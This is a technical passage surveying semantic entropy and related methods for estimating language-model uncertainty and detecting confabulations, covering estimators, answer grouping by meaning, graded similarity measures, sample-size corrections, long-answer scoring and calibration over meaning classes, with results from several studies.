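The formulas sum over every string that the model could write, but in practice only the sampled strings are available. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, use two estimates. The first relies on token probabilities. It adds the probabilities of the sampled answers in each class $C_i$ and divides by the total over all the classes found:

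$$\hat{P}(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde{p}(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} \tilde{p}(s \mid x)}$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the length-corrected probability of an answer. The division is necessary because these probabilities can add up to more than 1. With the token probabilities assumed earlier, the Paris class totals 1.13 and London 0.10. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.92 and 0.08 and an entropy of 0.28, somewhat below the true 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the length correction has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

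The second estimate, discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses each class's share of the samples:

$$\hat{P}(C_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\bigl[s^{(m)} \in C_i\bigr]$$

where $s^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th sampled answer. Five samples of "Paris", four of "It's Paris" and one of "London" give shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and so an entropy of 0.33. This version needs nothing but text. Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, because OpenAI did not disclose token probabilities at the time, and on other models it performed about as well as the first version.

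For the probability version, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) uses uncorrected sequence probabilities and divides by their sum over all the sampled answers. If repeated answers stay in that sum, a common string is counted twice, through its number of copies and through the high probability of each copy. In the ten-sample example, the Paris class would get 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.1 and London 0.1, for an entropy of 0.11. Counting each distinct string once would bring the entropy back to 0.33.

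The 2023 paper used another estimate again:

$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes found. This formula gives every class the same weight, however rarely the model produces it. In the Paris example it yields 1.20, although two classes can have an entropy of at most log 2, or 0.69. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, call the estimator improper because the program samples strings and not meaning classes. They recommend estimating the class probabilities first and then applying the ordinary entropy formula, which also performed better in their experiments. Two papers that report "semantic entropy" may therefore have computed different quantities.

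A small sample can also miss a meaning. If the model names London with probability 0.1, there is a 35% chance that London appears in none of ten samples, and the estimated entropy is then 0. Aichberger and colleagues deliberately look for other meanings by replacing words in an answer. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not.

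Their program finds the tokens whose replacement would change the meaning most and searches for substitutes to which the language model still assigns a fairly high probability. It then generates new answers from those points. Because this search over-represents unusual meanings, the program weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under ordinary sampling to its probability under the search.

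### The first experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open language models from Meta, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. For CoQA, the model answered conversational questions about a passage it could read, and for TriviaQA, it had to answer from memory.

The researchers marked an answer correct if its Rouge-L score against the reference answer exceeded 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. The rule suits short answers but can reject correct full sentences. Under the common version of the score, "The capital of France is Paris" gets 0.29 against the reference "Paris". The researchers also marked 200 answers per dataset by hand, and the rule's marks matched theirs 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA.

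With the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy had a clear but modest lead over length-corrected entropy on strings. Both datasets had ten samples per question.

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, entropy over strings | Average classes, correct answers | Average classes, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51% | 0.828 | 0.802 | 1.89 | 3.89 |
| CoQA | 82% | 0.767 | 0.753 | 1.27 | 1.77 |

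The last two columns show why the measure works on these datasets. When the model got a TriviaQA question wrong, its ten samples contained about twice as many distinct meanings as when it got one right. Counting the distinct meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, so computing the entropy added little to the count on TriviaQA but a good deal on CoQA. Semantic entropy's lead over string entropy grew with the number of samples, because larger samples contain more rewordings of the same answer, which grouping merges.

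Kuhn and colleagues also tried measuring uncertainty by the difference in probability between the two most likely strings. With a 13-billion-parameter model on CoQA, this measure reached an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing. The difference can be about the same whether the two strings are rewordings of one answer or two different answers.

The results depended on the sampling temperature and the rule for marking answers correct. Sampling worked best at a temperature of 0.5, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones too many bad answers. On CoQA, string entropy did better than semantic entropy at high temperatures, where many samples were nonsense that the comparison model could not group by meaning. The marking rule made almost no difference on TriviaQA, but on CoQA, requiring an exact match with the reference cut both AUROCs to about 0.67 and removed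 nearly all of semantic entropy's lead. An exact-match rule marks rewordings wrong, so a measure gains little from recognising them.

### The *Nature* study and what it detects

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a wider range of models and on full-sentence answers, whose wording can vary more. They ran six chat models, three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic, with 400 test questions each. They withheld the passages that come with some of these questions because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study.

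For each question, the program sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to measure entropy and one at temperature 0.1 to mark for correctness. GPT-3.5 judged entailment. GPT-4 did the marking: it compared the answer with the reference and decided whether the two meant the same. For a separate set of experiments with answers of a few words, the researchers marked an answer correct if its F1 score, a measure of shared words, exceeded 0.5. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUROCs for full sentences were:

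| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Self-judgement, with examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.10 higher than string entropy's, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 higher in the 2023 experiments. Longer answers are a likely reason for the larger gap, although the models, the marking rule and the entropy formula also changed. Semantic entropy performed similarly across model families and sizes, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81.

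Both studies graded answers against reference answers, so a valid answer missing from the dataset counted as an error, and high entropy on that question counted as correctly predicting the error. Tests of this kind cannot show whether high entropy means that the model doesn't know the answer or that it is choosing among several correct ones.

In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, a narrower goal than the title suggests. They define confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model that confabulates sometimes gives the right mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are the same.

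Entropy over meanings does not detect errors that a model repeats consistently. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, it may "lie" in pursuit of a reward, or it may reason badly in a systematic way. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, the entropy is 0 and the wrong answer receives the best possible score. More samples would not help, because each would repeat the error.

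The AUROC tests included such errors because the marking did not distinguish arbitrary mistakes from consistent ones. Suppose a model consistently repeats all its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Even with perfect grouping, those wrong answers tie with the correct answers at an entropy of 0, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.70 + 0.30/2 = 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

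They also infer that confabulations make up a large part of models' errors, because semantic entropy outperformed the trained probe, which could in principle detect other kinds of error. The result suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the probe was a simple classifier trained on 400 questions per dataset, and its low score may reflect its limits more than the mix of errors.

The researchers also applied the method to whole paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and the researchers labelled 150 factual claims from them by hand, 45 of which were false. Resampling the sentences directly did not work, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession. Both could be true, so the variation did not mean the model was uncertain about the facts.

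For each claim, the researchers therefore had GPT-4 write six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program measured the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. A claim's score was the average over its questions. In effect, the procedure replaced an open request, which has many good responses, with narrow questions that have one answer each. It was better at ranking true claims above false ones than two forms of self-judgement, although one of these was slightly more accurate when the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims, starting with the most doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues found that most of the procedure's errors came from poorly targeted questions.

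### Semantic entropy in recent comparisons

Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline, but it no longer leads every comparison. In the broadest recent test, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 measures on answers that small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models gave without written reasoning. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked fifth by AUROC on three of the four models and tenth on Qwen3 4B. The table shows some of the measures.

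| Measure | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Number of meaning classes | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Deg and EigV | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Self-judgement | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Deg and EigV score the similarities between all pairs of samples without first sorting the samples into classes. They ranked best overall across the Qwen3 and Llama models when Ou and colleagues combined results from seven evaluation metrics and three tasks: trivia, school mathematics and programming.

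Sequence probability does better than the meaning-based measures on some models and worse on others. On the Llama models, semantic entropy beat it by 0.15 and 0.22. On Qwen3 4B, sequence probability was ahead by 0.09, even though it does not account for rewordings. The short answers in TriviaQA, which leave less rewording to correct, cannot explain why the result differs so much between models on the same questions.

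Counting the meaning classes did at least as well as semantic entropy on all four models, and clearly better on the two Llama models, although semantic entropy had done better in the 2023 experiments. Grouping by meaning may therefore contribute more to the method's success than the entropy formula does.

Semantic entropy worked better when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, but other measures still scored higher. With Qwen3 1.7B, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.70 to 0.81, while Deg and EigV reached 0.84. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with one numerical answer each, semantic entropy scored 0.74 when the same model reasoned first. Deg and EigV scored 0.88, and BSDetector, which combines agreement between answers with the model's judgement of its own answer, scored 0.93.

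The ranking changes if an operator needs a fixed threshold for rejecting answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset still works on another. They set targets such as catching 80% of a model's wrong answers, chose the threshold that met each target on one dataset, and measured how far the share caught on TriviaQA was from the target. They averaged these gaps over all targets from 0 to 100%.

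With thresholds set on GSM8K, semantic entropy missed by an average of 7 percentage points on Llama 3 8B and 5 on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17 and 14 for Deg and 26 and 20 for self-judgement. Semantic entropy was one of the few measures, out of 19, that missed by less than 10 points on average for both models, whichever dataset the threshold came from. Operators have less reason to prefer it if they can set the threshold on questions like those the system will face. With thresholds set on other TriviaQA questions, semantic entropy missed by 4 and 6 points and Deg by 4 and 5.

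## Deciding whether two answers mean the same

Every measure that compares answers by meaning needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. Semantic entropy rises if the rule splits one answer into two classes and falls if it merges two different answers. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that researchers have mostly refined the formula applied after the comparisons, although the comparisons limit how well the measures work.

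### How much detail makes a different answer

A model asked "Where was Guy Fawkes born?" might answer "York" in six of ten samples and "Yorkshire" in the other four. All ten answers are correct, since York is in Yorkshire. Being born in York entails being born in Yorkshire, but not the other way round, so the two-way entailment test puts the answers in separate classes and the entropy is 0.67. A program that ignores the difference in detail puts them in one class, which gives an entropy of 0.

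The right choice depends on the question. If someone wants to know which part of England Fawkes came from, the two answers agree, but a visitor looking for the house needs the city. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* makes the same point with George Washington's birthplace. Virginia, the United States and Earth are all correct, but only Virginia is much use. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the rule was too strict. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. Semantic entropy flagged this as a confabulation, while entropy over strings did not.

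Researchers use different rules for deciding whether two answers mean the same, and often state the rule in the prompt for the grouping model. *VISTA* (2026) instructs the model to ignore differences in detail, while *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instructs it to separate answers that differ in date, number or specificity. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) groups answers that refer to the same real-world entity, which merges "Paris" with "Paris, France" but would separate York from Yorkshire. Entropies computed under different rules are not comparable, even for the same model and questions.

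Marking answers for correctness runs into the same problem. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) examines 493 answers that did not match the reference answer but that people accepted, and identifies level of detail as one of the causes. For example, "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" both give the location of that year's Citrus Bowl. A dataset used in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) lists the correct answers to each question from specific to broad. This helps with marking, but a program that groups answers still has to choose a level of detail.

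### Groups that depend on the order of comparison

The grouping procedure compares a new answer with only the first member of each class. This works if sameness of meaning is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But a comparison model makes mistakes, so its outputs may not be transitive. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classes might therefore depend on the order of the answers, although they noticed no problem when they inspected the results.

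A looser test makes the problem systematic. In their experiment with biographies, Farquhar and colleagues let two answers share a class if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, because DeBERTa was missing some genuine matches. Under this rule "York" matches "Yorkshire" and "Yorkshire" matches "Leeds", another city in the county, but "York" does not match "Leeds". If a model gives each answer once, the classes depend on which answer comes first:

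| Order of the answers | Classes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire, York, Leeds | Yorkshire + York + Leeds | 0 |
| York, Yorkshire, Leeds | York + Yorkshire; Leeds | 0.64 |
| Leeds, Yorkshire, York | Leeds + Yorkshire; York | 0.64 |

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) and *VISTA* remove the dependence on order by comparing all pairs of answers, linking those that match, and treating each connected set as one class. With the looser test, this would always put York and Leeds together, because both link to Yorkshire. So one vague answer can join any number of contradictory ones. The strict two-way test, applied without error, gives three classes and an entropy of 1.10 in any order, but it treats York and Yorkshire as unrelated.

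### How often the comparison goes wrong

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples each from TriviaQA and CoQA by hand. They found that their entailment model correctly judged whether answers meant the same 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, its accuracy fell to 61%.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, ran a harder check using POTATO, a dataset of 131 questions that each have more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4-turbo generated the questions, and a human annotator removed duplicates and any with only one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini then answered each question 100 times, and a person grouped the answers by meaning. Where that person found only one meaning, an entailment model separated 11% of the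 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, separated 20%. Such errors make a model look uncertain when it has only varied its wording.

Hoche and colleagues tested comparison methods on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs in which one correct answer was much longer than the other, such as a full sentence naming France's capital and "It is Paris." A general sentence encoder, which turns each text into a vector and compares the vectors, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) adds that entailment models often fail to match numerals with number words, so it converts all numbers to digits before grouping answers.

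To fix these errors, Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads each answer together with the question. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had another model mark each as correct or incorrect. The encoder learned to place two correct answers to a question close together, and a correct and an incorrect one far apart. They substituted the encoder into seven existing measures and tested these on three language models and three vision-language models, using three datasets for each model. Results improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. Semantic entropy's average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.73, and the best variant of any measure reached 0.76. Removing the question from the encoder's input lowered that variant's AUROC by about 0.02.

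Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline. Their standard semantic entropy baseline scored only 0.58 on TriviaQA, while Kuhn and colleagues and Ou and colleagues reported between 0.70 and 0.83. The training method also assumes that all correct answers to a question share one meaning. If the marker accepted both "camel" and "scorpion" as desert animals, the encoder would be trained to treat them as the same answer. If the reference listed only "camel", the encoder would be trained to treat "scorpion" as a mistake.

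### Graded similarity instead of groups

Hard groups record only whether two answers match, so York is as far from Yorkshire as it is from Cairo. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, keep the degree of similarity. For $m$ sampled answers, let $a_{ij}$ be the probability that answer $i$ entails answer $j$. They average the two directions and treat the answers as points in a network whose links have these weights:

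$$W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{ij} + a_{ji}) \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j W_{ij} \qquad L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each answer's total similarity to the whole sample, and $L$ is the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ show how nearly the network falls into separate pieces. Two measures follow:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij} \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

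Deg is the average dissimilarity between answers. EigV is a continuous version of the class count. It equals the number of groups when the answers fall into completely separate groups of identical answers, and partial similarity between groups lowers it. A third measure, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the answers and measures how far the answers lie from their centre.

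Averaging the entailment scores in both directions gives York and Yorkshire a similarity of 0.5. This score reflects their partial agreement but not which answer is broader, so *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) proposes a graph with directed links.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, put the similarities into a matrix $K$ with no negative eigenvalues and a trace (the sum of its diagonal) of 1. They take its von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

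$$\text{KLE} = -\sum_k \mu_k \log \mu_k$$

where $\mu_k$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. One common choice is the heat kernel $K \propto e^{-t(D-W)}$, in which similarity spreads along the links and $t$ sets how far. Semantic entropy is a special case. If every pair within a class has the entry $1/m$ and every other pair has 0, the non-zero eigenvalues are the classes' shares of the sample, so classes of nine answers and one answer give 0.33, as in the Paris example. Other kernels let two classes be partly alike.

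Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, do without the network. Their measure, semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE), is

$$\text{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(y_i, y_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $f$ is any similarity score and $\tau$ a scale factor. The exponential gives close neighbours the most weight, so one odd answer has less influence than it would in a plain average. SNNE also keeps the spread of answers within a class. It reduces to discrete semantic entropy if $f = \tau \log(1/m)$ within a class and minus infinity between classes, because the inner sum is then the class's share of the sample.

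The measures give the following results for three answers, assuming an entailment model that makes no errors. Kernel language entropy uses the heat kernel with its default $t = 0.3$. The weight of each link between two answers is the sum of the scores for the two directions, where entailment scores 1, no relation 0.5 and contradiction 0. SNNE uses $f = W$ and $\tau = 1$.

| Answers | Semantic entropy | EigV | Deg | KLE | SNNE |
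|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| York, York, York | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | −2.10 |
| York, Yorkshire, Leeds | 1.10 | 1.83 | 0.44 | 0.98 | −1.72 |
| York, London, Cairo | 1.10 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.10 | −1.55 |

Semantic entropy does not distinguish the last two rows, but all the graded measures do. The absolute values of the graded measures mean little by themselves. For example, kernel language entropy is above 0 even for three identical answers.

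These measures give each question a single score, which hides differences between its answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. Using a question's average accuracy as the confidence for all its answers gave an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, even though this score cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

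Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, score a particular answer $y^*$ by how much probability lies near it in meaning:

$$\text{SD}(y^* \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{p}(y_i \mid x)\, k(y^*, y_i)}{\sum_i \tilde{p}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the length-corrected probability of an answer, and $k$ is the closeness in meaning of two answers, from 0 to 1. If York, Yorkshire and Leeds have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each city has a closeness of 0.5 to the county, then York and Yorkshire both score 0.65 and Leeds scores 0.35. Qiu and Miikkulainen reported that their measure outperformed six earlier ones on four question-answering datasets and seven models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B.

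### Whether graded measures detect more errors

Graded similarity should matter most when answers are long. With Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of meaning classes. When all ten sampled answers to a question fall into separate classes, discrete semantic entropy is always log 10, or 2.30, so it cannot rank such questions by uncertainty.

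On five question-answering datasets and six models, SNNE had an average AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84, which was 0.01 to 0.04 above discrete semantic entropy. Deg, EigV and the text-only version of kernel language entropy did essentially no better than discrete semantic entropy. A version of kernel language entropy that also uses token probabilities beat ordinary semantic entropy by 0.01 on each model. SNNE's lead over discrete semantic entropy was wider when Phi-3-mini wrote summaries. With quality judged by BERTScore, an automatic comparison with a reference text, SNNE scored 0.64 and discrete semantic entropy 0.37 on a scale where random rejection of answers scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. In translation, SNNE scored 0.75 and discrete semantic entropy 0.70.

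McCabe and colleagues obtained a different ranking when they compared eleven measures on five models and three datasets. Kernel language entropy and EigV shared the top places, SNNE came sixth, and both forms of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. Differences in marking may explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues used word overlap both to compare sampled answers and to mark question-answering responses, which could favour their measure, whereas McCabe and colleagues used a language model as judge. The models, datasets and prompts also differed, so these results support using graded similarity more than any particular formula.

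### Meanings missing from a small sample

Even if every comparison is correct, an entropy estimate from ten samples tends to be too low. In the Paris and London example, the true entropy is 0.33, but the ten-sample estimate averages 0.27. The more classes there are, the more often the set of ten misses one. McCabe and colleagues calculate that ten samples should miss at least one class whenever there are more than four, if class frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common class is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on).

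Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. The standard clue is the number of species seen exactly once. Let $k$ be the number of meaning classes in $n$ samples and $f_1$ the number that occur once. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, and the number of classes that McCabe and colleagues derive from it, are

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n} \qquad \hat{S}_{\text{GT}} = \frac{k}{\hat{C}} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

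Strictly, $\hat{C}$ estimates how much probability the observed classes hold, not what share of all classes they make up. The two are the same only if all classes are about equally likely, so there may be more rare classes than the formula suggests. The formula also fails if every sample has a different meaning, because it then divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with EigV: their estimate $\hat{S}$ is the larger of the two, or EigV alone when all samples differ. They use it to correct the entropy:

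$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{q_i \log q_i}{1 - (1 - q_i)^n} \qquad q_i = \frac{k}{\hat{S}}\,\hat{p}_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of samples in class $i$. Scaling the shares down to $q_i$ leaves room for unseen classes. The denominator is the chance that a class of that size appears in the sample at all, so dividing by it gives rare classes extra weight to make up for others like them that the sample missed.

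Suppose that of ten answers to the desert question, five are camel, three are scorpion, one is fennec fox and one is rattlesnake. Then $k = 4$, $f_1 = 2$ and the estimated number of classes is 5, provided EigV is no higher than 5. The correction raises the entropy from 1.17 to 1.45.

McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten samples with semantic entropy from 100 samples. They used five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The correction reduced the mean squared error for every model on every dataset:

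| Dataset | Error, uncorrected (range over models) | Error, corrected (range over models) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.69–0.83 |

The correction occasionally overshoots. On three POTATO questions, a very rare second meaning appeared among the first ten samples from Gemma 3 12B, which raised the estimate as if there were many more meanings. For detecting wrong answers, the corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth out of eleven, ahead of the uncorrected versions, but the estimated number of classes alone did at least as well.

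The correction improves only the estimate of how widely the answers are spread. In the desert animal example, it makes the model look more uncertain even though all ten answers are correct. The estimated number of classes also does not indicate how many valid answers a question has. On POTATO, the number of meanings that GPT-4o-mini produced in 100 attempts had little correlation with the number of correct answers.

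Where token probabilities are available, one can directly calculate the total probability of the strings that were not sampled. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, subtract the total probability of the distinct sampled strings from 1. If "Vatican" has probability 0.48 and "Vatican City" 0.32, the strings not in the sample have a total probability of 0.20. The calculation must include the token that ends an answer, because otherwise the figure for "Vatican" also covers "Vatican City". On 500 TriviaQA questions with Falcon 40B, this remainder detected errors about as well as entropy over strings and worked even with a single sample. But it does not account for rewordings or for how the observed probability splits between answers.

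### Long answers

Two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other, because each contains details that the other leaves out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, therefore compare long answers sentence by sentence. For $m$ sampled texts $r_1, \ldots, r_m$, their measure averages how strongly each sentence's content is supported by the other texts:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{|r_i|}\sum_{s \in r_i} P(\text{entail} \mid s, r_j)$$

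where $|r_i|$ is the number of sentences in text $i$. This rewards partial agreement, but it can count an omission as disagreement. Suppose two biographies have four true sentences each and share two of them. If the entailment model finds no support for the others, the uncertainty is 0.5, the same as for two biographies that contradict each other on half their content.

Sentences often contain several facts, so other methods split a text into claims and score each one. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim into questions and asked the model those questions again. This deals with omissions by making the model address the same fact every time. They treated uncertainty as maximal if more than half of the new answers said that the information was unknown or unavailable. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) also scores claims, but it applies a von Neumann entropy to alternative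 tokens and accounts for how their meanings relate.

Asking a question about each claim works only if the question has one correct answer. If a biography mentions one of a novelist's twelve books, the model may answer "What did she write?" with a different title each time. The entropy is then high even though every title is correct, which is the desert problem within a single claim. A narrower question, such as "In what year did her first novel appear?", avoids this, but a program has to detect which questions need narrowing.

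Nobody has a satisfactory way to compare two long answers that are both good but include different content. A method that counts omissions as disagreement penalises legitimate choices about what to include, but one that ignores omissions can miss an invented detail that appears in only one answer, because nothing in the other answers contradicts it. Scoring claims separately can identify doubtful statements, but averaging those scores does not show whether the chosen content as a whole answers the request. Nguyen and colleagues leave answers of several sentences to future work, and Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues call for methods that directly model how broader and narrower answers relate.

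## Measuring calibration over meanings

A measure such as kernel language entropy can rank answers by uncertainty, but its scores are not probabilities. Measuring calibration requires a probability for a particular answer and a way to decide whether that answer is correct. With free-form answers, the probability depends on how a program groups texts by meaning, and the judgment of correctness depends on how it grades them.

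### Turning texts into classes

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, treat a language model as a classifier by using a collapsing function $B$ that maps each text to a meaning class. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" both map to the class Paris. As in semantic entropy, the probability of a class $k$, written $\pi_x(k)$, is the total probability of the texts in that class.

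The model's prediction is the most probable class, $k^*$, and its confidence is the probability of that class. This probability is estimated by sampling 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and calculating the share that fall into the class. If 35 of them fall into the class Paris, the confidence is 0.7. For most mathematical responses, a program extracts the final answer. For the rest, a second language model shortens full sentences to their core and decides which answers agree.

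The model is calibrated with respect to $B$ if

$$P\bigl(B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

where $y$ is the reference answer. This is ordinary calibration with meaning classes in place of answers. The definition works for any grouping of texts, even by first letter, and a model can pass for one grouping and fail for another. It tests only the top class. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the probabilities of all classes to be right at once, because correcting them all would take more adjustments than training could teach.

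### Why training on tokens might calibrate meanings

Ordinary training penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the actual next token, and it does not use meaning classes. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration over meanings can emerge anyway, because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss with a simple change.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions, but its top class is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every text in the top class by 0.64, and then rescaling everything to total 1, lowers the confidence to 0.6. The average log loss per question falls by

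$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.3} = 0.023$$

A well-trained model should already have made such an easy gain. But a model writes one token at a time, so it has to begin the adjustment with its first token. It must therefore estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up with a Paris-type answer, though it doesn't have to estimate whether Paris is correct.

The full argument has three steps, with different levels of support:

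| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model that knows throughout how likely it is to end in its top class needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment | Proved |
| Training finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a related but weaker result |
| A model is calibrated with respect to $B$ exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss | Proved for any $B$ |

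Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the last step, in which a model that could gain little from these adjustments is nearly calibrated. The full argument is still a conjecture, because the proofs cover what a model could compute and what calibration is equivalent to, but not what training produces. It also applies only to questions like those in the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

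### Base models, tuned models and written reasoning

By this argument, base models, which are trained only to predict text, should be calibrated when they answer directly. The argument does not cover models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of penalising poor predictions of a text. Nor does it cover chain-of-thought answers, where the model writes out its reasoning first and often cannot predict its conclusion in advance.

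Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematical problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and larger or more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. The table shows calibration errors, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, for Qwen3 14B on OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level mathematics.

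| Answer style | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.030 | 0.951 |
| Full sentence | 0.024 | 0.504 |
| Chain of thought | 0.202 | 0.154 |

The figure of 0.951 warrants some caution. An overconfident model's error cannot exceed its share of wrong answers, so at most about 5% of these predictions were right. Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when asked for only the final answer, and the researchers discarded responses longer than 15 characters, so the remaining responses may not be typical.

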